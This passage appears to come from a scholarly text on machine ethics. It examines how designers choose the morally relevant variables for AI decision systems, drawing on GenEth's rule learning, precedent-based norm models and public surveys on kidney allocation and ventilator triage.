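Some of these entries are debatable. For example, a generous reader of Ross could include humiliation under non-maleficence. But only the two kinds of harm appear on every list, and four of the ten variables appear on just one. Appearing on a single list is a poor reason to drop a variable. Gratitude can probably be dropped, but either Mrs. C's capacity to decide or a blow to the head could settle the case.

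### Why no list is neutral

Hardman and Hutchinson's objection, that leaving out facts settles part of a moral debate in advance, has a more general form with four premises:

1. A model can give a fact weight of its own only if the fact is among its variables.
2. Moral theories disagree about which facts have such weight.
3. Leaving out a fact therefore rules out every theory that gives it weight of its own.
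4. No practical list can include every fact to which some theory gives weight.

Every practical list therefore rules out some theory. For Ross, the promise to Mrs. C's daughter matters even if she never learns that the agency broke it, but in a theory based only on welfare, the promise matters only through its effects.

Gert reported that every moral disagreement he had met in seven years on his ethics committee rested on a disagreement about facts. That would make the second premise much less troubling in practice. In the later article, though, he named four sources of specifically moral disagreement. People disagree about how to rank harms, whom the rules fully protect, what would follow if everyone knew an exception was allowed, and how to interpret the rules. Differences in ranking affect only the weights, but a dispute over whom the rules protect affects the list itself. If Mrs. C has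 a dog and the care home takes no pets, somebody has to decide whether the dog's fate, which none of the five lists mentions, is a variable.

A designer can respond by including every variable that appears on any of the lists. This combined list rules out fewer theories than any single list, because someone who thinks the promise has no importance of its own can give it zero weight. But the number of possible descriptions grows quickly as variables are added. Even if all ten variables in the table had only two values, they would produce 1,024 descriptions, and 20 such variables would produce 1,048,576, far more than any ethicist could judge. Some theories or laws also forbid the machine to use certain variables, as the German commission did with age. If a program learns its weights from examples, a forbidden variable on the list may gain influence without anyone intending it.

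Choosing one theory gives a shorter list and a clear reason for each entry. But if the theory is wrong, the model can't correct the mistake, no matter how many cases it learns from.

For a society whose members disagree, Conitzer and colleagues also consider using only the moral values that everyone shares. Applied to the five lists, this would leave only the two kinds of harm. The robot would ignore Mrs. C's request, because Ross's list has no variable for it, and it would ignore whether she is thinking clearly. Keeping only the uncontroversial values is therefore drastic. The union is the best of these options for a first list, because an unnecessary variable takes time and data but can be removed later.

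### One act, several descriptions

A moral principle applies to an act only under some description. If the robot messages the nurse, it breaks a confidence, calls for help and follows agency policy. Ross observes that acts in general have many true descriptions like these, and he holds that whether an act is right depends on all the morally significant kinds it belongs to. But a designer can know the principles about confidences and helping without noticing that a confidence is involved or who needs help. The descriptions have to come from something other than the principles, and if the designer overlooks one, the corresponding variable will be missing from the list.

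Philosophers call this the problem of relevant descriptions and have discussed it mostly in connection with Immanuel Kant. Kant tested a maxim, or personal principle, by whether a person could will that everyone act on it. False promises fail, because if everyone made them, nobody would believe a promise. Elizabeth Anscombe objected in 1958 that the test is useless until someone settles which descriptions of an act may go into the maxim. In Gert's example, "Never be the first to arrive at a party" fails the test, since there could be no parties if everyone followed it, yet nobody thinks it immoral. But a guest might describe the same behaviour as arriving a quarter of an hour late, which everyone could do.

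Onora O'Neill replied in *Acting on Principle* (1975) that the relevant description is the one in the maxim the person is actually acting on. This stops people from passing the test by inventing a convenient description afterwards. But it doesn't help someone who sincerely fails to notice that a confidence is involved. It doesn't help with a robot either, because a robot has no maxim until its designers write one.

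In her 1985 article *The Practice of Moral Judgment*, Barbara Herman dealt with the failure to notice features of a situation that need moral attention. She argued that people come to Kant's test with "rules of moral salience", which they learn as children and which pick out these features. (By salience she means what ought to attract notice, not merely what does.) The rules alert a person that, say, an injury or a deception is present, and deliberation starts from there. They are not themselves duties. They can be wrong, as when a community brings up its children not to notice harm to outsiders. Herman thinks people can criticise and correct the rules by considering what respect for persons requires.

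Her account is plausible for people, but a robot has no upbringing. The list of variables has to take its place, and it will have the blind spots of whoever writes it. Even the first sentence about Mrs. C's accident has a blind spot. She "falls in the bathroom", which would still be true if a visiting grandson had pushed her, but would leave out the most important fact. Her request for secrecy would then look like fear. None of the lists in the table would have made the robot check whether she was pushed, because they all started from the word "fall". Designers can guard against this by describing the event and each option in several ways, including how each person involved would describe them.

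### Endlessly many facts

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, the difficulty of stating in logic what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves alone. The philosopher Daniel Dennett broadened the problem in a 1984 essay, *Cognitive Wheels*. He imagined a robot that must rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon. The designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions, and it is still deducing trivial ones when the bomb explodes. A third robot, designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, is busy identifying thousands of them to ignore when its bomb goes off.

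The moral version of the argument runs as follows:

1. Every situation has endlessly many facts.
2. Almost any fact can become morally relevant in combination with others.
3. So nobody can safely dismiss a fact without checking it against the others.
4. Each check takes time.

The conclusion is that nobody can finish checking. The colour of Mrs. C's bath mat illustrates the second premise. It seems irrelevant, but the robot's camera might miss blood on a dark red mat. The number of combinations also grows quickly, since 30 facts form 435 pairs and more than a billion possible groups.

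In a 2009 article, *What Does the Frame Problem Tell us About Moral Normativity?*, Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons argue from the frame problem that exceptionless general principles probably can't capture all of morality, and that people don't need them to be good at moral judgment. Others have reached a similar view without relying on the frame problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, one prominent position is that nobody can codify the relevant considerations, and some philosophers add that a reason can count for an act in one case and against it in another. Kierans and colleagues report that current approaches to evaluating language models offer no general method for identifying morally relevant features.

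One reply is that designers can start with what matters and work outwards, instead of starting from the facts. They can ask what could harm Mrs. C, then how the robot would detect bleeding, and consider the bath mat only if it gets in the way. They never have to examine the mat's colour and dismiss it. Gert's ten questions work like this. The difficulty remains, because "What harms would this cause?" can have endless answers, but the questions give designers a direction in which to search.

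It also helps that the robot has only six options, because a fact that could not favour one over another doesn't matter. This reply is strong for a robot that does one job in one sort of place, but much weaker for a general assistant.

People also judge well without checking everything, so good judgment can't require exhaustive checking. Horgan and Timmons would agree, but people having this ability doesn't mean that a machine has it. Programs that learn from examples can pick out important facts without an explicit search, but experiments would have to show how reliably they do this with moral facts.

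Ross wrote that any act will probably bring good or evil to many people in ways the agent cannot foresee, so nobody ever knows for certain that an act is right. We are still more likely to act rightly if we reflect than if we act on a whim, and Ross thinks "we must be content" with that. This standard suits the case of Mrs. C, who may be bleeding while the robot deliberates. The frame problem shows that no search can prove a list complete, but designers can still make a good list and improve it.

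### Making and recording a first list

A design team could proceed in this order:

1. Write down the decision and every option, including delay and asking a question.
2. Go through each source separately and note any fact that could favour one option over another. Reject nothing yet. (A language model can suggest more candidates at this point, if people check them.)
3. Describe the event and each option as each person affected would, and as a suspicious outsider would. Add whatever new facts come up.
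4. Turn each note into a variable with definite values, and split any that combine different kinds of harm.
5. For each variable, write two situations that differ only in its value and seem to call for different verdicts. If nobody can, set the variable aside and record why.
6. Note how the machine would learn the value, and include "unknown" wherever it might not.
7. Show the list to people who had no part in making it, and continue until several in a row add nothing.

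Four entries from the record for Mrs. C's robot might look like this:

| Variable and values | Source | Reason for the decision | How the robot finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blow to the head: no, possible, yes, unknown | Nurse | Keep: silence may be right after a bruised knee but not after a blow to the head | Asks her; checks its recording of the fall |
| Able to decide now: yes, doubtful, no | Mental Capacity Act | Keep: a clear-headed request may deserve respect where a confused one does not | Asks her to explain the risk in her own words; refers doubtful cases to the nurse |
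| Reason for secrecy: privacy, fear of a care home, pressure from someone, unknown | Gert's third question; a suspicious outsider's description | Keep: if the person who pushed her told her to keep quiet, the request is not freely hers | Asks her in private; often "unknown" |
| Gratitude owed: yes, no | Ross | Set aside: nobody could write a pair of situations in which it changed what this robot should do | – |

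The third column matters most when the robot or its job changes. A team adapting the model for a human carer would have to reconsider gratitude, because Mrs. C may often have been kind to that carer.

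## Finding variables through experts' verdicts on cases

A designer who has gathered candidate variables from books, laws and interviews still needs a way to find those everyone overlooked. The Andersons' program GenEth helps by learning a rule from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases and looking for cases with the same description but different verdicts. Unlike MedEthEx, which came with three duties, GenEth starts with no variables, and an ethicist adds them as the cases require.

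### Learning a rule from six drivers

The main example in *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) is a car that can take over from its driver or leave the driver in control. The cases involve a driver who is speeding, drifting out of lane or about to hit something. For each case, the ethicist names the facts that matter, scores both actions on them in whole numbers, and marks the better action. The program then infers whether to increase each variable, as with respect for autonomy, or reduce it, as with harm.

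The six driving cases need five variables, all of which should be increased: preventing a collision, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit, and preventing imminent harm to people. For example, a driver may be speeding to get a passenger to hospital. With the variables in that order, leaving the driver in control scores (0, 0, +1, −1, +1) and taking over scores (0, 0, −1, +1, −1). The ethicist judges that leaving the driver in control is better, so the program subtracts the scores for taking over and stores the result, (0, 0, 2, −2, 2), as a right answer and its reverse, (0, 0, −2, 2, −2), as a wrong one.

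| Case | Better action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver avoids an object by moving into a clear lane | Leave | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver weaves in and out of lane with nothing ahead | Take over | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver speeds to a hospital | Leave | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Driver brakes for a hay bale with another car close behind | Take over | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
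| Driver goes far over the limit for no apparent reason | Take over | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| Driver is about to hit a person and has not braked | Take over | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Like MedEthEx, the program learns by inductive logic programming. The conditions it looks for are lower bounds on the differences. Every bound starts at its lowest possible value, so every answer passes. The program then raises the bounds until the wrong answers fail. If a right answer fails too, the program adds an alternative set of bounds for it.

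After the first case in the table, the program needs only one bound, which allows the better action to be at most 1 point worse on autonomy. The case of the weaving driver contradicts this bound, because taking over is the right action even though it is 2 points worse on autonomy. The program must then count an action as better if it is either at least 1 point ahead on staying in lane or at most 1 point behind on both staying in lane and autonomy.

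From all six cases it learned that one action is preferable to the other if any of these holds:

- it is at least 1 point ahead on staying in lane
- it is at least 1 point ahead on preventing a collision
- it is at least 1 point ahead on preventing harm
- it is at least 1 point ahead on speed and at most 1 point behind on harm
- it is at most 1 point behind on each of lane, autonomy, speed and harm

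The condition that combines speed with harm separates the two speeding drivers. Taking over from the reckless driver meets the condition because it gains 4 points on speed and loses none on harm, but taking over from the driver heading to hospital fails it because that loses 2 points on harm.

The rule drawn from these six cases can contradict itself, though. Suppose a child runs into the road, the driver does not react, and the car could miss her by swerving into an empty lane. Under the rule, swerving is preferable because it is 4 points ahead on harm, but staying put is also preferable because it is 2 points ahead on lane. None of the six cases set staying in lane against preventing harm, so the program left the lane condition unqualified. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that the rule does not cover everything a driving system would need, and that more cases would refine it. Adding the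 child's case would be enough to correct this fault, because the variables were adequate and only the rule was wrong.

### When two verdicts clash

A missing variable causes a different kind of failure. Remove harm from the list, and suppose that the two speeding drivers exceed the limit by the same degree. (This variation is not in the paper, where the reckless driver is going much faster.) The scores, in the order collision, lane, autonomy, speed, become:

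| Driver | Leave | Take over | Leave minus take over | Ethicist's verdict on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding to a hospital | (0, 0, 1, −1) | (0, 0, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 2, −2) | Right |
| Speeding for no reason | (0, 0, 1, −1) | (0, 0, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 2, −2) | Wrong |

The program has now recorded the same four numbers as both a right answer and a wrong one, and no set of bounds can both accept and reject them. GenEth detects this contradiction and prompts the ethicist to resolve it. If both verdicts are correct, the ethicist can add a variable or widen the range of an existing one. Restoring harm to the list makes the differences (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) for the hospital driver and (0, 0, 2, −2, 0) for the reckless one. If the reckless driver was going much faster, the ethicist can instead score speed from −2 to +2 rather than −1 to +1, which changes the reckless driver's differences to (0,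 0, 2, −4).

Either repair removes the contradiction, but the resulting cars behave very differently. With only the wider range, the program can fit both verdicts with a rule that the car takes over whenever the speeding is bad enough. That car would stop a driver who was going very fast because his passenger was bleeding to death. The program cannot determine which repair is right, so the ethicist has to know why the verdicts differed.

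In the published scores, the reckless driver already has the higher degree of speeding, so an ethicist who entered only these two cases and forgot about harm would have seen no contradiction, because the difference in speed would have been enough to separate them. The other cases would have exposed the missing variable. Without harm, leaving the driver in control has the same differences, (0, 0, 2, 0), for the driver who moves into a clear lane and the driver who is about to hit a person, but the verdicts are opposite.

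Anderson and Anderson's *GENETH* describes an earlier trial in which GenEth also ran into contradictions. The trial concerned whether a medication-reminder robot should notify an overseer when a patient does not take a dose. In the first case, missing the dose would harm the patient, so notifying was right and harm was added to the list of variables. In the next, the dose would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the patient did not want it. The ethicist judged that the robot should not notify, but the only new variable named was benefit, which favoured notifying. The program then prompted for a variable that favoured not notifying, and the answer was respect for the patient's autonomy. This check needs only one case, because a variable must be missing if the right action is not better on any of those listed.

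In the next case, the dose would clear up debilitating symptoms. The verdict was to notify, yet the scores matched those of the patient who would have been a little more comfortable, so the user widened the range for benefit. In the last case, the patient stood to gain only a small benefit but would not respond to the robot at all. The verdict was again to notify and the scores again matched those of an earlier case, but this time the user added a variable called interaction. The earlier work with MedEthEx had no such variable, so this is a fair example of a contradiction leading someone to a new variable.

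It is less clear that interaction was the right variable. Another ethicist might have resolved the contradiction by lowering the score for autonomy instead, on the grounds that a patient who has not answered has not made a choice. A contradiction shows that something is missing but does not identify it.

The earlier paper allows a third option, changing one of the verdicts. The program has to permit this because experts make mistakes. But anyone who wants a short list of variables can easily keep it short by changing verdicts. A team using this method should record each changed verdict and the reason for it, as it would for a rejected variable.

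Anderson and Anderson count it in the program's favour that the trial recovered the three duties of MedEthEx, which had not been built in. The program found the gaps, but a person filled them, and anyone who knew the earlier work would probably have chosen those three duties.

### Gaps that cause no contradiction

Leaving out a variable cannot cause a contradiction if the variable has the same value in every entered case. If all the drivers are awake, for example, recording that fact would not distinguish any two cases. But without it, the rule from the six driving cases would leave the car to a driver who had fainted on a straight, empty road, because taking over would count as a loss of autonomy with no offsetting benefit.

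GenEth prompts the ethicist for new cases that reverse an earlier verdict, contradict an earlier case, or involve combinations of duties missing from the rule. These prompts are useful, particularly the one for contradictions, because few people would look for problems in a rule that seems to work. But the ethicist still has to think of cases like the driver who faints. No one can work through all the combinations either, because the ranges from the six driving cases allow 18,225 possible sets of differences, even if many of them could never occur on a road.

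Subtraction also loses some information. The difference between a good result and a neutral one can be the same as the difference between a bad result and a terrible one. If people should take more care, or ask for help, when every option is bad, GenEth cannot learn a rule that reflects this.

Anderson and Anderson deliberately leave time and probability out of their principle, treating them as "meta-features" that affect the values of its variables. The harm score would thus already include the chance that a waiting pedestrian will step into the road. This can work, but somebody has to combine the severity and likelihood of an injury into one whole number. Two ethicists who agreed on both might still choose different numbers, and they would seem to disagree about ethics when they differed only on how to do the calculation.

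### The Ethical Turing Test

To evaluate GenEth's rules, Anderson and Anderson gave what they call an Ethical Turing Test to five ethicists, one of whom worked on the project. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to judge a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. In the Andersons' version, a machine passes if enough of its verdicts match an ethicist's. The 28 questions covered medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. About 60% were cases from which GenEth had learned. The ethicists agreed with GenEth in 123 of 140 answers (88%), and a majority agreed with it on every question.

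These figures somewhat overstate how well the program did. The project's own ethicist agreed with it on all 28 questions, while the four from outside the project agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. Their 17 disagreements fell on 11 questions. A majority of the five always sided with the program, so no question had more than two dissenters. The four must therefore have split evenly on six of the 11 questions and had a single dissenter on the other five.

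Each dilemma had only two possible actions, so choosing at random would have matched an ethicist's answer about half the time. The paper reports no overall score for the 11 or so questions that were new to the program, and it doesn't compare GenEth with a simpler rule, such as always choosing the action that prevents more harm.

The test is weakest as a check on the variables. One of the driving questions read only "The driver is mildly exceeding the speed limit". An ethicist who reads this cannot object that the program ignores whether the driver is drunk, because the question doesn't mention it. Anderson and Anderson believe they could raise agreement by rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features more pointedly. The rewording would make the test a cleaner check on the rule, but it would also tell the ethicists which facts to consider. It would be better to ask the dissenters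 what they had imagined about each case, since some may have been thinking of a fact that the program did not record. It would also help to show ethicists full accounts of real events while someone else scores those events for the program.

### Stored cases and precedents

GenEth condenses its cases into a rule. Other programs keep the cases and compare new ones with them, in the tradition of casuistry, the practice of reasoning from settled cases instead of general principles. In 2003 Bruce McLaren published a program of this kind for professional engineering ethics. According to Anderson and Anderson, it predicts which stored principles and cases are relevant to a new dilemma but does not judge the dilemma itself.

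Such a program gives no verdicts, so it cannot report a contradiction between them. A user who reads two similar cases with opposite outcomes may notice the fact that separates them, but the program will not identify it. The advantage of storing cases is that a full account can contain facts that nobody has yet thought to score. Anderson and Anderson object that case-based reasoning would not give them the short, exact statement of what is ethically relevant that they want. The same objection applies for a designer who needs a list of variables, although the stored cases would be a good place to look for candidates.

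In 2022 the philosophers Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty proposed that machines acquire norms the way common-law courts make law, through decisions in particular cases that later decisions must respect. *Towards a generalized Reason Model* (Thölke 2024) describes their two examples, a robot that looks after children and a procedure for choosing among people who need a donated organ. The system would collect decisions by observing people, or by using machine learning to extract the facts from written documents. It would then work out what those decisions imply for a new case. *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto 2023) presents this as a way to build norms bit by bit, from many sources, in response to particular circumstances.

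A decision on a new case can add a variable to the model. In an invented example, Lucy asks for a biscuit just before dinner, and her mother says yes because Lucy has been swimming. This sets a household rule that children who have been swimming may have a biscuit, and it ranks swimming above the closeness of dinner. The next day Ben, who has also been swimming, asks his father for a biscuit, and his father refuses because Ben has toothache. The father has distinguished the mother's case, as lawyers say, by pointing to a fact that was absent from it, so her rule still stands but now has an exception for toothache. A childminding robot that follows both decisions has to start recording toothache, which nobody had listed as a variable beforehand.

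On an account that the legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed from work by A. W. B. Simpson, a later decision may only narrow the earlier rule, and the narrower rule must still give the earlier result. The father therefore could not restrict biscuits to swimmers whose dinner is an hour away, because Lucy's dinner was not.

In GenEth, a new variable is usually added because two verdicts conflict, and the ethicist has to work out how the cases differ. In the precedent method, whoever decides the later case states the difference as a reason, which explains the new variable. The method still depends on knowledge of the earlier case. If Lucy also had a toothache and nobody recorded it, the father's reason does not distinguish the two children.

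The method can also admit variables too easily. If the father had refused because Ben is a boy, the new rule would be narrower than the old one and would still give Lucy her biscuit, so it would meet both conditions. The conditions keep decisions consistent but don't ensure that the stated reasons are good, so somebody still has to review the reasons before a robot acts on them.

Decisions from many people will also conflict. Thölke notes that parents from several families are unlikely to agree on every situation. Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* presents a model that does not assume past decisions are consistent. GenEth, by contrast, prompts for a repair as soon as two cases contradict each other. Tolerating conflict is more practical for a robot that learns from thousands of households, but it can remove the warning that a variable is missing. A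 team could let the robot keep working while a person checks the conflicting cases for a missing variable.

GenEth and McLaren's program are now part of the field's history. Machine Ethics, the Andersons' project page, dates GenEth to 2012–14 and lists later work on how a value-driven agent can explain itself and on using public opinion in policy decisions. Research on precedent has been more active. Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, defend using factors that lie between basic facts and the question a court must decide. For Mrs. B, who misheard the robot, "did not hear the question" would be a basic fact and "not fully autonomous" an intermediate factor. Separating them would improve on GenEth, where a single score for autonomy can hide the facts behind it. *Hierarchical Precedential Constraint* (2023) also adds intermediate steps, in order to explain AI systems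 by treating their training examples as decided cases.

Others have taken up case-based methods for AI more widely. *Case Repositories* (2023) proposes them for aligning AI systems and draws on casuistry and American case law. WWTF, a research fund in Vienna, describes a project by the logician Agata Ciabattoni, the AI researcher Mateis and Horty that aims to automatically translate large collections of norms, such as traffic regulations, into a form that AI systems can use and explain.

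### Relying on consensus

GenEth learns only from cases on which ethicists agree, in line with the Andersons' view that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. Anderson and Anderson expect this to leave plenty for machines to do, because they think people agree more readily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. When ethicists disagree, GenEth can show whether they differ over which variables matter, their degrees, or their weights. Anderson and colleagues point out that an adviser like MedEthEx can also pass a disputed decision to its user.

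A car often can't stay out of a disputed case. In the driving example, leaving the driver in control is one of the two options, and it is what happens if the car makes no decision. Staying out of disputed cases therefore amounts to leaving the driver in control in all of them. That may be a sensible default, but it is a moral choice and needs its own defence.

A more basic objection is that experts can agree and still be wrong. Suppose someone had run GenEth with a panel of doctors before medicine began to stress patient autonomy. The doctors might well have agreed, case after case, that a doctor should press on whenever the treatment would help. Harm and benefit would have accounted for all their verdicts, so the program would have found no contradiction and would not have added autonomy as a variable.

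Any other method that takes its correct verdicts from people also has this problem, including surveys of the public. The Andersons describe the consensus as revisable, so a later panel could reopen the old cases. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) makes a related criticism, that machine-ethics systems designed to accommodate several moral views collapse into a single one. GenEth is open to this criticism because it turns all participants' verdicts into one principle, and people whose verdicts differ have no effect on it.

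Keeping only the agreed cases also discards some of the best evidence about variables. Two ethicists may disagree about the patient who won't respond because one imagines that he is asleep and the other that he is angry. Asking them what they imagined may resolve the disagreement and reveal a new variable, the reason for the patient's silence. So even a designer who accepts the Andersons' rule about when machines should act has good reason to leave the disputed cases out of training but discuss them with the people who disagreed.

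## Asking the public which variables should count

Designers can also ask people outside the medical profession, whose lives may depend on the decision. If all the doctors on a panel overlook patient autonomy, they won't discover the omission by consulting each other. Researchers have tried asking the public most thoroughly about kidney allocation, where organs are scarce and a computer already makes some of the choices.

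### From a hundred answers to three variables

Some patients have a friend or relative who would give them a kidney but is medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, these patients swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that helps the most patients. Often several sets would help the same number. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other patients have type B and donors with type A. The first patient can swap donors with either of the others, so one of the two type B patients gets a kidney and the other keeps waiting.

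In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked the public how to break such ties. They recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person named four facts about patients that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories and discarded facts that the existing US algorithm already used, such as medical compatibility.

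| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health that depends on behaviour, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 |
| General health | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future after surgery | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

Freedman and colleagues kept only categories that more people wanted to include than exclude. Of these, they used the three mentioned most often, because mentions dropped sharply after the third. (The instructions gave age as an example, which probably raised its count.) Criminal record and contribution to society passed the first filter and were left out of the model only because few people mentioned them. Freedman and colleagues suggest that 30 of the 100 people might have said yes to criminal record if asked directly.

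Each of the three variables then got two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs. A new group of 289 people each chose who should get the kidney in every pair, which produced 8,092 choices.

### From choices to weights

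To turn choices into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which can also rank players from the results of their matches. It gives each patient i a score p(i), chosen so that the probability of a participant preferring i to j comes as close as possible to p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). With the most popular patient fixed at 1, the scores were:

| Age | Light drinker, no cancer | Light drinker, cancer | Heavy drinker, no cancer | Heavy drinker, cancer |
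|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.000 | 0.236 | 0.103 | 0.036 |
| 70 | 0.070 | 0.024 | 0.011 | 0.003 |

The model predicts that about 70% of people would choose a young light drinker with cancer (score 0.236) over a young heavy drinker without it (score 0.103), since 0.236 / (0.236 + 0.103) ≈ 0.70. Dividing one score by another shows how much each variable mattered. Being 70 instead of 30 cuts a patient's score by a factor of 9 to 14, heavy drinking by 6 to 10, and cancer by 3 to 4. These factors depend on the values used in the survey and would probably have been different if the older patient had been 45 or the cancer still active, so they are not general weights for age or health.

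Scores of 1 and 0.236 for two patients mean that about 81% of people would pick the first, not that saving the first is four times as important. Nor did anyone in the survey compare, say, two patients with three. Freedman and colleagues therefore use the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of patients it can match, then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that match that many.

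In 20 simulations of five years each, the standard and new algorithms both matched about 62% of pairs. The standard algorithm matched all eight kinds of patient at about the same rate, whereas the new one matched the highest-scoring kind nearly twice as often as the lowest. Almost all the difference was among the pairs that are hardest to match, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

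Freedman and colleagues then replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, and the matches hardly changed. In a tie between two patients, the one with the higher score gets the kidney, however small the difference. So a variable that people want to count only slightly can decide the outcome whenever two patients are otherwise alike. When scores only break ties, it makes sense to spend more effort choosing the variables than setting precise weights. Weights would matter much more if the scores could also override the number of patients saved.

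### What people do with the variables

Clicking on a patient doesn't show why a participant chose that patient, so several of the same researchers later held interviews to find out. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public in 2024. The participants first said which facts about patients should and shouldn't count, then chose between two patients three times, explaining themselves as they went. Each patient's description gave the years of life they would gain, their number of dependents, level of obesity, weekly working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and number of serious crimes.

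Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about a variable during the study. One had said that working hours shouldn't matter, but then used them as a sign of quality of life when comparing two patients. Two others reconsidered their views on dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons.

Participants also dropped variables that they had called relevant. One ignored a two-year difference in waiting time because the other patient stood to gain five more years of life. The same participant saw no difference between leaving one child without a parent and leaving two, and counted only whether a patient had any dependents. A weighted sum can't represent this, because it adds the same number of points for each dependent, and this participant would add points for the first but none for the second.

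That problem is easy to fix by recording "any dependents: yes or no" instead of the number. A harder problem is that one participant gave waiting time more weight when the patients were close on everything else. The weight then depends on how the two patients compare, so a score calculated for each patient separately can't capture it. Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that a plain weighted sum would miss. Some of these rules came from information given in the interview. Several people counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, after hearing that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

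Two people can also use the same variable for different reasons. Some participants looked at past drinking to predict whether a patient would take care of the new kidney. Others thought that people who had ignored warnings bore some responsibility for their illness. Both groups would have chosen the light drinker in Freedman's survey, but good evidence that a patient had permanently stopped drinking would satisfy the first group and not necessarily the second.

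Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these habits are. Keswani and colleagues also took two of their three comparisons from an earlier study in which many people changed their answers when they saw the same pair again. Judgments might be steadier in easier cases. But one participant is enough to show that a variable can be on the list in the wrong form.

### Open question or fixed list

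The way researchers ask can greatly affect the answers, as it did for pregnancy in two surveys reported in *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* (Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2022). The researchers ran both surveys in Britain during the Covid-19 pandemic, when hospitals feared running out of ventilators. In June 2020 they asked 525 people to name facts that doctors should and should not consider in deciding who gets one. That winter they asked 505 other people to rate 30 facts drawn from the first survey on a seven-point scale from −3 (counts strongly against the patient) to +3 (counts strongly in the patient's favour), with 0 for facts that shouldn't count.

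| Fact about the patient | Named it unprompted as relevant | Answer when it was on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnant | 3% | 86% in favour |
| Has waited a long time | 5% | 84% in favour |
| Wants to be on a ventilator | 12% | 55% in favour |
| Has dependents | 36% | 57% in favour |
| Has a criminal history | 5% | 46% against if violent, 21% against if not |

An open question measures which facts come to mind, which is closer to salience than to relevance. A designer who used it alone and kept the most popular answers would have missed pregnancy and waiting time. A fixed list corrects this only for facts that somebody has already thought of. Vaccination status was missing from the list of 30 because there was no vaccine yet. A list can also suggest answers that people would not have given on their own. Ten people in the first survey refused to name any relevant fact, five of them because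 they thought that choosing patients by their features was unfair in itself.

The two surveys also differ on age. In the first, 81% named it. In the second, only 21% thought being older should count against a patient, and the average answer slightly favoured the older patient. Most of the reasons people gave for naming age were medical, such as life expectancy and the chance of recovery. According to Chan and colleagues, *Which factors should be included in triage?* (Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues, 2020) had found that people in Britain preferred an older but less frail patient to a younger, frailer one. Age was therefore probably a proxy for prognosis for many people, and a model should record the prognosis itself if doctors can estimate it.

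Using both formats takes little extra effort. Researchers can use an open question to collect candidate variables, then test them as a fixed list with new people. The kidney interviews suggest repeating the open question after people have worked through some cases, because several interviewees noticed at that point what they had left out.

### Stated and inferred relevance

A variable has stated relevance if people say that it should count, and inferred relevance if their verdicts change with it. Freedman and colleagues used stated relevance to choose their variables and inferred relevance to weigh them. People's verdicts can also reveal considerations that they might not think to mention, as a study of queue-jumping illustrates.

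Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, described 25 situations at a deli, a bathroom and an airport security check, and analysed the answers of 301 people. In one, a customer has dropped his soup spoon and wants another without queuing again. In others a customer wants a second soda, or a traveller's flight leaves in 20 minutes. Participants said whether cutting in was acceptable. They also rated seven other things:

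- the effect on everyone in the line taken together
- the effect on the first person in line
- the effect on someone in the middle
- the effect on the last person
- the effect on the person cutting in
- what would happen if everyone in that situation cut in
- how likely the situation was to arise

The researchers themselves recorded the place, the reason for cutting in, and whether the person wanted the main thing the line was for.

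People disagreed about many of the situations, and no simple rule, such as letting anyone cut in who doesn't want the main service, accounted for their answers. Their verdicts correlated most strongly with ratings of what would happen if everyone did the same, which resembles Gert's question about what would follow if everyone knew that an exception was allowed. How much the person cutting in would gain seemed to make no difference. People judged cutting in at the airport differently from cutting in at the deli or the bathroom. *When is it acceptable to break the rules?* (Loreggia 2024), a later version of the study, reports that a model built on these kinds of variable captured people's judgments more accurately than standard machine-learning methods.

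Good prediction doesn't show why the variables predict people's verdicts. Someone who already dislikes queue-jumping may rate its consequences as worse. Awad and colleagues had half the participants rate the consequences first and the other half judge first, and found no difference in the verdicts on any of the 25 situations. Rating the consequences therefore probably didn't change people's verdicts, but their verdicts may still have influenced their ratings.

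People's stated views on which variables should count can also conflict with what their choices imply. Only 20% of the people in Chan's second survey said a disability should count against a patient. Yet in an earlier experiment that Chan and colleagues cite, people who had to choose between patients showed a small preference for those without disabilities. Similarly, the Moral Machine's users favoured women in forced choices but mostly set the gender slider to equal treatment.

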